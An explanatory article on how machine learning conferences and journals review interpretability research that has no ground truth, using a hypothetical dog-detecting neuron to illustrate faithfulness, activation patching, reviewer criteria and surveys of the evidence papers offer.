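# How machine learning venues judge interpretability research without ground truth

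## What does it mean to say that interpretability has no ground truth?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained machine learning model works, or why it gives a particular output. The model is usually a neural network, a program built from layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier layers and passes on a number of its own, called its activation. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the connections between neurons during training, but they don't specify the computation that results, and the finished model comes with no description of it. In machine learning, ground truth means an independently known correct answer that a result can be checked against. Interpretability researchers usually have none, and conferences and journals must still decide which of their explanations to publish.

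Suppose a researcher studies an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as "dog", "cat" and "car". The researcher picks one neuron, runs fifty thousand photographs through the network and finds the nine that activate the neuron most. All nine show dogs. The researcher publishes them in a paper and calls the neuron a dog detector.

### What would make the claim true

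In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give conditions for a similar claim about a neuron and the word "blue". The neuron's activation should be large wherever the word appears and close to zero elsewhere, and changing it should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Likewise, a dog detector would have to respond to dogs in general, respond very little to anything else, and affect what the network outputs about dogs. The nine photographs show only that the neuron's strongest responses are to dogs. It might respond only to dogs on grass, or it might respond to cats almost as strongly.

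Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difficulty with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They imagine a "pet" neuron that activates only on the dogs and the cat, and score four labels for it. Recall is the share of activating pictures that the label fits. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

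| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" score the same on recall, while "pet", "dog" and "cat" score the same on precision. Oikarinen and colleagues think the most common test is perhaps to show people the top pictures and ask whether the label fits. This test measures only recall, so the nine photographs support "animal detector" as well as they support "dog detector".

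In this small example, "pet" is the right answer because the neuron was made up to follow that rule. Nobody chose the rule for a neuron in a trained network. Anyone with access to the network can compute the neuron's activation on any picture, but they have no correct description to compare with the paper's. The possible descriptions also go well beyond the example's four labels, and include snouts, fur of a certain length, and patterns that no language has a word for.

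### Why a test set does not settle it

Most claims in machine learning can be checked against ground truth. To show that a classifier recognises dogs, researchers hold back some labelled photographs during training, then run the classifier on them and count how often its output matches the label. Anyone with the same photographs can repeat the count. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual metrics need only predictions and ground-truth labels.

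The classifier's accuracy does not show what the neuron responds to. It can get 96 per cent of the held-back photographs right whether the neuron responds to dogs, to fur or to lawns, because the labels describe only the photographs. Barez and colleagues write that two models can behave identically on a test and compute in very different ways, with one relying on features that carry over to new situations and the other on shortcuts that fail there. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They did die less often in the data, because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital using the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away from them, and a good score on past patients would not have revealed the problem.

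People cannot provide ground truth by labelling neurons the way they label photographs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that anyone who could supply the right explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. Researchers also do not agree on what makes an explanation right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is motivated partly by the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation, and proposes testing whether two models share an interpretation without having to write it down.

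"No ground truth" means that researchers lack both known answers and an agreed standard for judging answers. A researcher can address the second problem by stipulating a standard, as Oikarinen and colleagues do when they define a good explanation as one that lets a person approximate which inputs activate the neuron. Under this definition, the dog claim can be checked against recorded activations, at least for the pictures in the test. But the definition leaves out the neuron's effect on the output, which other researchers think is what needs explaining.

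### What interpretability papers explain or produce

Interpretability researchers study more than neurons. A saliency map, for example, is a picture that marks the parts of an input that mattered to the output. One common method computes how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the network's score for "dog", then makes the most influential pixels bright. The map may highlight the snout, but it doesn't show how the network gets from the snout to "dog", and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

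A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer to predict a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. If the probe succeeds, the layer carries that information, but the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, which can have millions of entries. Researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, such as dogs and car bonnets. Somebody still has to name the features, commonly by looking at the inputs that activate them most, which brings back the problem of the nine photographs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on whether the move away from neurons was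 necessary. It found that one large class of neurons in language models gives as sparse a description as SAE features do.

A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a small language model that predicts C after the sequence A B C A B. One component copies information about each symbol to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. At the second B, a later component called the induction head uses that information to locate C and predict it.

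Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. For example, researchers have found a direction in language models' activations that they can add to make a model refuse more requests, or remove to make it refuse fewer. Barez and colleagues caution that this result does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

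### Testing by intervention

Steering belongs to a wider family of experiments in which the researcher reaches into the network and changes something. Ablation removes a component's activation, or overwrites it with zero or an average, to see what changes. Activation patching overwrites it with the value that the same component had in another run. For a component S and an input x, the effect is

effect(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S overwritten),

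where M is some score taken from the output, such as the score for "dog" minus the score for "cat".

Suppose this difference is 4 on a photograph of a dog and −3 on a photograph of a cat. The researcher copies the supposed dog neuron's activation from the dog run into the cat run, and the difference there rises from −3 to 0.5. The patch has recovered 3.5 of the 7 points between the two runs, or half. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide that recommends patching over ablation in most situations, stresses that the direction of copying matters. Copying from the dog run into the cat run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If the network has a second neuron doing the same job, the first can be sufficient without being necessary, and a researcher would need both experiments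 to discover this.

These experiments can show that the neuron affects the model's dog score, which photographs alone cannot, but they do not show that it detects dogs specifically. Ablating a neuron that responds to fur would also lower the dog score, so the researcher would have to measure the effect on cats and bears as well to rule this out. The results are seldom clean. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

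### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that papers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A developer could train a second model on human-written explanations to add "because of the ears and the snout" to every dog photograph, regardless of what the classifier had used. The reverse case gets less attention. If the neuron responds to a fine texture found in fur, carpets and gravel, a paper reporting this would be faithful, but many readers would find the explanation odd and unsatisfying compared with "dog detector".

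An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in assessing faithfulness. That is a strong conclusion for a field whose papers rely so much on pictures, but it follows from their premise that a reader with no access to the computation can judge an explanation only by how it looks.

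Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that false but convincing explanations create unsupported confidence in AI. Language models add to this concern because they explain themselves in fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may conflict with faithful self-explanation, and notes that most evaluations of such explanations assess plausibility.

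Measuring faithfulness directly would resolve all this, but nobody can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg would also give up yes-or-no verdicts. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will be wrong about some inputs, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, and where. Several explanations may also fit the same model equally well.

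### Three levels of evaluation and many aims

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation in the field relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and offered a taxonomy that researchers still use.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, or, in the running example, engineers try to trace the classifier's mistakes with and without being told about the dog neuron. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline.

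Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task, which is cheaper and allows more participants. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out how to change the input to get a different output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation computes a proxy, such as how few features an explanation uses, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier human experiments have shown that the proxy tracks something people need, and they list choosing proxies as an open problem.

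The taxonomy sorts evidence by how close it comes to real use. Even evidence close to real use may not show whether an explanation is true of the model, since the system with the random highlights could do well in an experiment with real experts on a real task.

How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for, and Lipton found the field's aims "diverse and occasionally discordant". Some researchers want users to trust a model. Others hope to find causes in the world, learn whether a model will work in new conditions, give decision-makers useful information, or check that decisions are fair. A doctor shown similar past cases may learn something useful even if those cases don't show how the model works. A person refused a loan needs reasons they can contest and prove wrong. The dog neuron helps neither of them, though it may interest a scientist studying how networks represent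 animals. Lipton therefore asks authors to define interpretability before claiming it and, for explanations made after training, to state an objective and show evidence of meeting it.

### How a conference decides

Much of this work is published at large conferences, which review papers on a fixed calendar. The International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2026), took submissions for its 2026 meeting until 28 January. Reviewers, who are other researchers in the field, had from 12 February to 12 March to submit their reports. Each reviewer grades a paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, recommends a decision from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. The authors write a rebuttal, the reviewer responds, and the authors reply once more, with each message limited to 5,000 characters. The reviewer then writes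 a final justification.

An area chair is a researcher who oversees the reviews for a batch of papers. Under the area chair instructions of ICML (2026), each paper should have four assigned reviewers and must receive at least three high-quality reviews. The area chair then writes a summary judgement, called the meta-review, and recommends acceptance or rejection under the supervision of a senior area chair. Under the same instructions, area chairs should judge by the content of the reviews, not just by average scores.

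ICML asks reviewers on its form whether a paper's claims are well supported, and NeurIPS (2026), the other large general conference, asks the same in its guidelines. A reviewer can check a proof line by line, or compare a new classifier's accuracy with that of older ones, but the reviewer of the dog-detector paper must first decide what would count as support.

Authors and reviewers use five substitutes for the missing ground truth. The oldest and easiest to produce is the figure, such as the row of nine photographs. User studies test whether people can use the explanation, for instance to predict which new pictures will activate the neuron. Faithfulness scores measure how well the explanation matches the model's behaviour, often by deleting or patching whatever the explanation picks out. Some researchers build or train a network whose mechanism they already know, such as one with a dog detector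 in a particular place, and check whether the method finds it. Others ask whether the explanation helps with a practical task, such as stopping the classifier from calling wolves dogs, and whether a simpler tool would work as well.

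## What have venues told their reviewers to look for?

Few venues have told reviewers which of these five substitutes to accept. Most ask whether the evidence supports the claims and leave each reviewer to decide what evidence an interpretability claim needs. Venues differ more in how important they want a finding to be and in how they treat authors who admit they are guessing.

### Distill and its worksheet

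Distill was an online machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021 and published well-known articles on neurons and circuits. Its editors wanted "outstanding communication", often through interactive diagrams. They warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. They accepted new results and also better explanations of old ones.

Distill's reviewer worksheet has eleven scores, each from 1 to 5. One is for the significance of the contribution, given the article's length. Five are for communication: structure, writing style, diagram style, how much the diagrams or other "tools for thought" contribute, and readability given the difficulty of the topic. The last five are for correctness and integrity: how well the evidence supports the claims, how critically the authors assess their own limitations, how easy the results are to replicate or falsify,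 whether the article cites relevant work, and overall honesty.

Two of these scores concern diagrams, and only one is directly about support for the claims. The editors gave no weights, so a well-illustrated article with weak evidence would not necessarily have been accepted. Presentation and evidence are also hard to separate in interpretability. A Distill article on the dog neuron could have let readers browse photographs at every level of activation instead of just nine, and a reader who found cats among the moderate activations would have had grounds to reject the label. The editors listed interactive diagrams, notebooks and open-source code among the things that make a result easier to replicate or falsify.

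Distill also welcomed "thoughtful conjecture as long as it is clearly presented as such". An author could publish the nine photographs with the guess that the neuron detects dogs, provided the article called it a guess. This suits a field where people often have an idea about a mechanism before anyone knows how to test it. But later authors can easily cite a published conjecture as a finding.

Review continued after publication. Readers could raise problems in public, and if the author did not address a significant one, Distill could display it in the margin of the article. Reviews of published articles were also public.

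### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams and prose, and then had to accept or reject the work of authors they had been mentoring. An editor who contributed enough to deserve co-authorship had a conflict of interest. Editors also wrote a noticeable share of the journal's articles, because few other people did this kind of work, and some critics saw this as a kind of corruption.

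The editors had also stopped believing in their original reason for running a journal, which was that peer review would make institutions take interactive articles seriously. After four years they concluded that the more liberal institutions would have done so anyway, and that peer review had not persuaded the more conservative ones.

Distill's editors came to favour self-publication for most papers, partly because they had doubts about review itself. They granted that review can filter out poor work and give junior researchers feedback, but they were not sure how many errors it catches. They pointed out that most papers have an audience of a handful of researchers, the same people journals ask to review them. Reviewers had put far more effort than usual into Distill's discussion articles, where they felt that the paper mattered and that their criticism would count as a scientific contribution.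 The editors also thought that authors who ask colleagues for comments often get quicker and more useful feedback than a journal provides.

That last argument is weaker for interpretability than for most of machine learning. Colleagues the authors choose are likely to share their ideas about what a good explanation looks like, and without ground truth, judgments of a paper depend heavily on those ideas. An outsider who thinks nine photographs prove very little may be more useful than a colleague who is used to seeing such evidence.

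### Two communities with different venues

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how interpretability researchers came to publish in separate places. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in the journal Distill's Circuits thread, a series of articles by researchers at the AI company OpenAI that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which were attracting growing scepticism. Researchers from the series then moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and published their next reports online as the Transformer Circuits Thread, named after the type of network behind most language models.

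People from outside academic machine learning also took up interpretability research, many because they worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss such risks. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would help developers build dangerous systems.

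Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had built a peer-reviewed literature on similar questions. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020. These researchers were already training probes, studying single neurons and debating whether a correlation showed that a model used a piece of information. They had also learned to distrust some of their methods, because many probes without proper controls had appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

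When the mechanistic community began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained that it was rediscovering their work. For example, in a popular guide, the leading mechanistic researcher Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, objected that another paper ignored about five years of research, including improved baselines. A reviewer from the NLP community would probably have asked for those baselines, which many forum readers would not have known about.

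Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into the two communities by their authors' backgrounds and contacts. This method is rough, but the techniques overlap too much to sort papers by technique. The two groups now share speakers but still hold their own meetings. BlackboxNLP held its ninth workshop in Budapest in October 2026, alongside the NLP conference EMNLP. The mechanistic researchers started a workshop series at the general machine learning conferences.

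### The mechanistic workshop and its "fair fight"

The organisers of the 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which accepted 93 papers, gave reviewers three criteria: originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to the workshop's topics. They did not define technical strength. Papers could be four or eight pages long, with unlimited appendices that reviewers did not have to read, so a control experiment in an appendix might not have influenced the decision.

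The call for papers gave authors a better idea of what the organisers wanted. They invited "qualitative, biologically-inspired analysis" of a network's components, which would cover a careful description of a single neuron. They also welcomed rigorous negative results, software, tutorials and position papers.

They listed topics for discussion that included which metrics researchers should use to validate an interpretation, how to avoid spurious explanations, and how to keep qualitative work rigorous. They also acknowledged the criticism that researchers cherry-pick toy tasks, and asked for cases where mechanistic methods win a "fair fight" against strong alternatives such as fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples). If a paper claimed that knowing about the dog neuron helped engineers fix the classifier, a fair fight would compare their fix with training the classifier on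 more photographs of dogs.

The organisers invited a fair fight, though, and did not require papers to win one to be accepted. The prizes suggest that they still cared about testing. Three of the five winning papers had titles about how to test, measure or trust interpretations, including *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

The workshop has since run twice more. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended in 2025. They designed the 2026 programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Broadly, the debate is over whether to aim for tools that work on practical problems or for a full account of how networks compute.

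The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received more than twice as many submissions in 2026 as for its previous edition, seven months earlier. In *An analysis of AI generated content* (2026), its program chairs write that a noticeable share resembled "AI slop". Anyone can now have an AI system run some experiments and produce something that looks roughly like a conference paper. Careful presentation is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that somebody spent weeks on the work, and an editor would learn much less from Distill's communication scores today than in 2020.

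### Where a circuit would fit at NeurIPS

For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS asked authors to choose one of five contribution types for each ordinary research paper. Nobody could change the choice after submission. Reviewers use the same form for every paper but interpret its criteria according to the contribution type.

The general criteria are quality, clarity, significance and originality. For quality, NeurIPS asks reviewers whether the paper is a complete piece of work and whether its authors are honest about its weaknesses. For significance, a paper can earn credit for handling a difficult task better than earlier work, or for advancing understanding "in a demonstrable way". Originality does not require a new method. The General type uses these criteria unchanged, and there are four other types.

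| Type | Main contribution | What reviewers should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Correct arguments under suitable assumptions; experiments are optional |
| Use-Inspired | An approach to a specific real-world application | A need that people outside the NeurIPS community already had, and methods that suit it |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea too broad to validate in one paper | Strong support all the same, and the potential to change how people work or think |
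| Negative Results | The understanding of a negative result | A surprising result on an important question, with a deeper analysis behind it |

The choice can be hard for a paper like the well-known *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023). It describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Wang et al. tested their explanation for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, using quantitative criteria. The results supported the explanation but also revealed gaps in it. The paper appeared at another conference, ICLR, three years before NeurIPS introduced its types.

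Theory would be wrong for this paper because the evidence is experimental. Use-Inspired would also be wrong, since no one outside the field needed to know how GPT-2 small handles these sentences. Negative Results would suit a different paper, perhaps one that shows a widely accepted circuit fails on slightly different sentences and explains why.

Concept & Feasibility looks like a better fit, because Wang et al. present their circuit as evidence that people can understand large models mechanistically. NeurIPS (2026) published example papers to help authors choose a type. One example for this type introduced a new kind of network and tested it on a range of tasks based on a single collection of handwritten digits, so narrow experiments need not rule a paper out. But reviewers must still find strong support for the broad claim, and they could reasonably doubt that one circuit in one small model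 shows much about large ones.

That leaves General, where NeurIPS expects most papers to go. The judgement here depends a lot on how a reviewer reads the word "demonstrable". One reviewer might accept the three scores as a demonstration. Another might object that they measure only how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour, and that a different circuit could do equally well. Reviewers would credit Wang et al. for honestly admitting the gaps, but could still judge the paper incomplete because of them.

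If the three criteria had been its main contribution, the paper might have belonged in NeurIPS's separate track for evaluations and datasets, where NeurIPS would put a paper that mainly contributes a new fairness metric. None of the example papers is about interpretability, so authors in the field have to choose a track by analogy.

### How much importance a paper needs

ICML tells its reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact. A paper can be sound even if its contribution is modest, and an exciting idea has to meet the same standard as any other. ICML also tells reviewers to check that the experiments test the hypotheses, and to reward authors for being open about limitations.

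ICML's overall recommendation combines a paper's soundness with its expected impact. To recommend a clear accept, a reviewer should find the evaluation good and expect the paper to have high impact in one sub-area of AI or at least moderate impact in several. A solid paper with some weakness, such as limited evaluation, gets a weak accept, which ICML asks reviewers to use sparingly. A study of one neuron could therefore get the top score for soundness and still have trouble being accepted.

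The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave reviewers four questions to answer about each paper submitted to its 2026 meeting: what problem it tackles, whether its approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether it supports its claims, and whether it contributes new and valuable knowledge. A paper does not have to beat earlier results on a benchmark, which helps interpretability researchers because they often don't have one.

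ICLR also lets reviewers ask for additional experiments, as long as these are limited and check the existing results. For example, a reviewer of the dog-detector paper could fairly ask the authors to measure the neuron's response to cats and bears, but not to map the whole circuit around the neuron, which would turn the work into a different paper.

ICLR does not require authors to compare their work with papers that have appeared only as preprints. Much of the mechanistic interpretability community's early work appeared in blog posts instead of preprints. NLP researchers had complained that this community ignored their published papers, but they can use ICLR's rule as an excuse to ignore its blog posts.

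In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the ICLR program chairs describe reviewing as a judgement of correctness and significance. They regard correctness as "mostly objective", though sometimes very laborious to check, and significance as "entirely subjective" and a matter of a community's taste. In interpretability, taste also affects the judgement of correctness, because researchers still dispute the standard for deciding whether, for example, nine photographs and an ablation are convincing evidence of a dog detector.

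The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has gone furthest in removing significance from the acceptance decision. Its *Acceptance Criteria* consist of two questions: whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and tell reviewers to assume that a paper would interest someone if they are unsure. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a modest contribution is no reason to reject a paper. TMLR tells reviewers that editors judge importance separately, by giving notable accepted papers public endorsements called certifications.

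When the claims go beyond the evidence, TMLR lets authors either add evidence or reduce the claims. The dog-detector paper could meet the first requirement by stating only that the nine photographs that activate the neuron most strongly, out of fifty thousand, all show dogs. That claim is hard to dispute, but it no longer explains what the neuron does, and many readers will still infer that it is a dog detector.

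The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, has taken almost the opposite approach. It publishes research on how to make advanced AI systems act in line with human values. Its editors want claims that would still matter if one deleted any particular model, dataset or benchmark from the paper. The submissions they decline without review include interpretability papers that report findings about a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish".

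The reduced dog paper would fail this test, and the GPT-2 circuit might well fail too. A proof that top-activating photographs cannot distinguish between certain labels would be in scope. A refutation of a published result would also be in scope, since the editors want more negative results.

Of these venues, only the Alignment Journal explicitly treats a common kind of interpretability evidence as insufficient. Its rule helps prevent a literature full of isolated observations, but it also excludes careful descriptions of single models, which a researcher might need before knowing what general claim to make.

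### What reviewers ask for in practice

Written criteria do not show how reviewers apply them, but ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the comments in more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. Reviewers tended to criticise low-rated papers for their writing, experiments and methods, and to praise high-rated ones for novelty and sound methods. The analysis covers all of machine learning, so it does not show whether interpretability papers attract different complaints.

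In 2025, after reading the authors' replies, reviewers raised 23 per cent of scores, lowered about 1 per cent and left the rest unchanged. Scores rose more often after replies that offered evidence than after vague defences, but the strongest predictors were the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who never saw the others' scores, so they could not tell how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from pressure to agree.

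For its reviewer guide, ICLR's organisers chose two real reviews as models of good practice, and these show the requests in more detail. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and neither is about interpretability.

The first reviewer leaned towards acceptance but wanted to know which theorems were new. They also asked for performance graphs with and without the authors' improvements in several test environments, and an experiment on how the method's main setting affects the results.

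The second reviewer recommended rejection, partly because the paper never clearly showed that the problem it addressed was real. The reviewer asked eleven questions about the experiments, mostly about missing details, and objected that the authors relied on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected. The paper also claimed that the new method learned a better internal representation than a rival did, which the reviewer called an "over-claim not supported by the results".

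A reviewer of the dog-detector paper could make many of the same requests, since any paper can omit details, lack results on other datasets or exaggerate its claims. But the other two reviewers could also look at the reward to see how well each method had performed, and the dog-detector reviewer has no such number.

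## What evidence do published papers offer?

Several groups of researchers have counted the kinds of evidence that interpretability papers offer in place of such a number. Their percentages are hard to compare because they sampled different papers and used different definitions, and some had a language model read the papers.

### Counts from conference papers

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences, 2014 to 2020, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, 361 remained, 312 of which introduced a new method. They read the main text of each paper, but not the appendices, and recorded how its explanations were evaluated.

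Of the 312 papers, 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, like the nine dog photographs. Another 58 per cent had some quantitative evaluation, 22 per cent had a user study, and some had both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5 per cent of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

Some quantitative evaluations measure something other than faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues sorted the measurements by twelve properties, including correctness (their word for faithfulness) and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). Seventy-three papers measured only one property, and it was often coherence. For example, given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, authors might calculate how much of the saliency map falls on the dog. If the network had used the lawn instead, a faithful map would get a poor score.

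Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, studied more recent papers. They started with papers whose abstracts mentioned explainability or interpretability, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select those mainly about explaining machine learning models. This left 617 papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and from ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They then used the model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

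| What the authors claim to offer | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Experiments showing a concrete practical benefit | 76% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A user study | 11% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who use these results to argue for a checklist for explainability papers, deliberately asked only about claims because they did not trust a language model to judge the quality of a faithfulness test. The 56 per cent is therefore the share of papers whose authors say they tested faithfulness, however weak or strong the tests were. The sample is also loosely defined, since a paper counts as interpretability research if its authors call it that, as Srinivas (2026) admits in *Explainability Research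 Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*.

### How reliable is a language model's count?

To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues picked 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered the questions themselves. Their answers matched the model's on 22 of the 25.

This check establishes very little. It covered only 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers, and agreement on 22 of them is compatible with a true rate of about 70 to 96 per cent. It also covered little more than one paper per question, so it can't show whether any particular row of the table is accurate. Some questions were easy. Under 1 per cent of the papers dealt with speech recognition, for example, so a model that always answered "no" to that question would nearly always be right.

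A few errors matter more when a feature is rare. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 12 per cent of the papers that had none, it would find user studies in about 12 per cent of papers even if nobody had run one. An error rate that high is unlikely, because a user study is fairly easy to recognise, but the check is too small to rule it out.

A larger check of a similar survey gives some idea of the mistakes to expect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) used a language model to grade papers on a five-level scale for how strongly they presented a model's written reasoning as a way to understand it. A person then graded 100 of the papers without seeing the model's grades, and the two grades were within one level of each other 80 per cent of the time. The language model gave high grades to ten papers that the person did not. In nine of these, the person found no claim that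 written reasoning helps people understand a model. Those papers used it for another purpose, such as training, though they might contain words like "explanation" or "audit". Gemini might similarly have credited some papers with testing faithfulness when they only discussed it.

### Why 0.7 per cent and 11 per cent can both be right

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure for user studies. The researchers worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these had a phrase about testing with people in the title or abstract. The researchers read all 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had evaluated an explanation with people.

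Moshkovitz and colleagues checked every paper in their sample for user studies, while Suh and colleagues checked only the 253 and in effect counted the other 18,001 as having none. A paper was among the 253 only if its title or abstract had a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The word "study" was not on the list, so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 40 radiologists" would not have matched.

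The two samples also differ. Moshkovitz and colleagues took papers from three selective conferences. Suh and colleagues included papers from any field if the title or abstract mentioned explainable AI, so a paper that only applied an existing method to loan data would count.

Both percentages can therefore be correct for what they measure, but 128 papers is a minimum. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in healthcare alone, and one field is unlikely to account for nearly two-thirds of all such work. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search could have missed papers, and calculate that the share would be only 7 per cent even if the true count were ten times as high.

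They read the 237 relevant papers more closely and found that 109 did not evaluate their explanations with people, although all 237 had a phrase about human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. Of the 128 that did, 13 did not report how many people took part.

### Do mechanistic papers claim more than they show?

Two smaller surveys cover mechanistic interpretability and compare what authors claim with what their experiments can support.

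Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before an experiment can single out one cause. Researchers who use activation patching, for instance, usually assume that the patch does not also switch on a second pathway that is normally idle. Lin and Liu chose ten papers, including the one by Wang et al. on the GPT-2 circuit. None had a section setting out its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In five, including Wang et al., the authors used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what must be true for the score to support it. Another three did this in part.

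Only one person coded these ten papers. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, using only the abstracts and basic details. They again reported that no paper had a section on assumptions, which means little because an abstract would not contain one. They also found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score as causal support, depending on how they settled disagreements between the coders.

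Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, used a language model to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They ranked the claims and methods on three levels: observing a correlation, changing something and measuring the effect, and establishing either what would have happened otherwise or that a mechanism is unique. For example, a probe that can read "dog" from a layer provides first-level evidence, but saying that the layer "encodes" dogs is a third-level claim.

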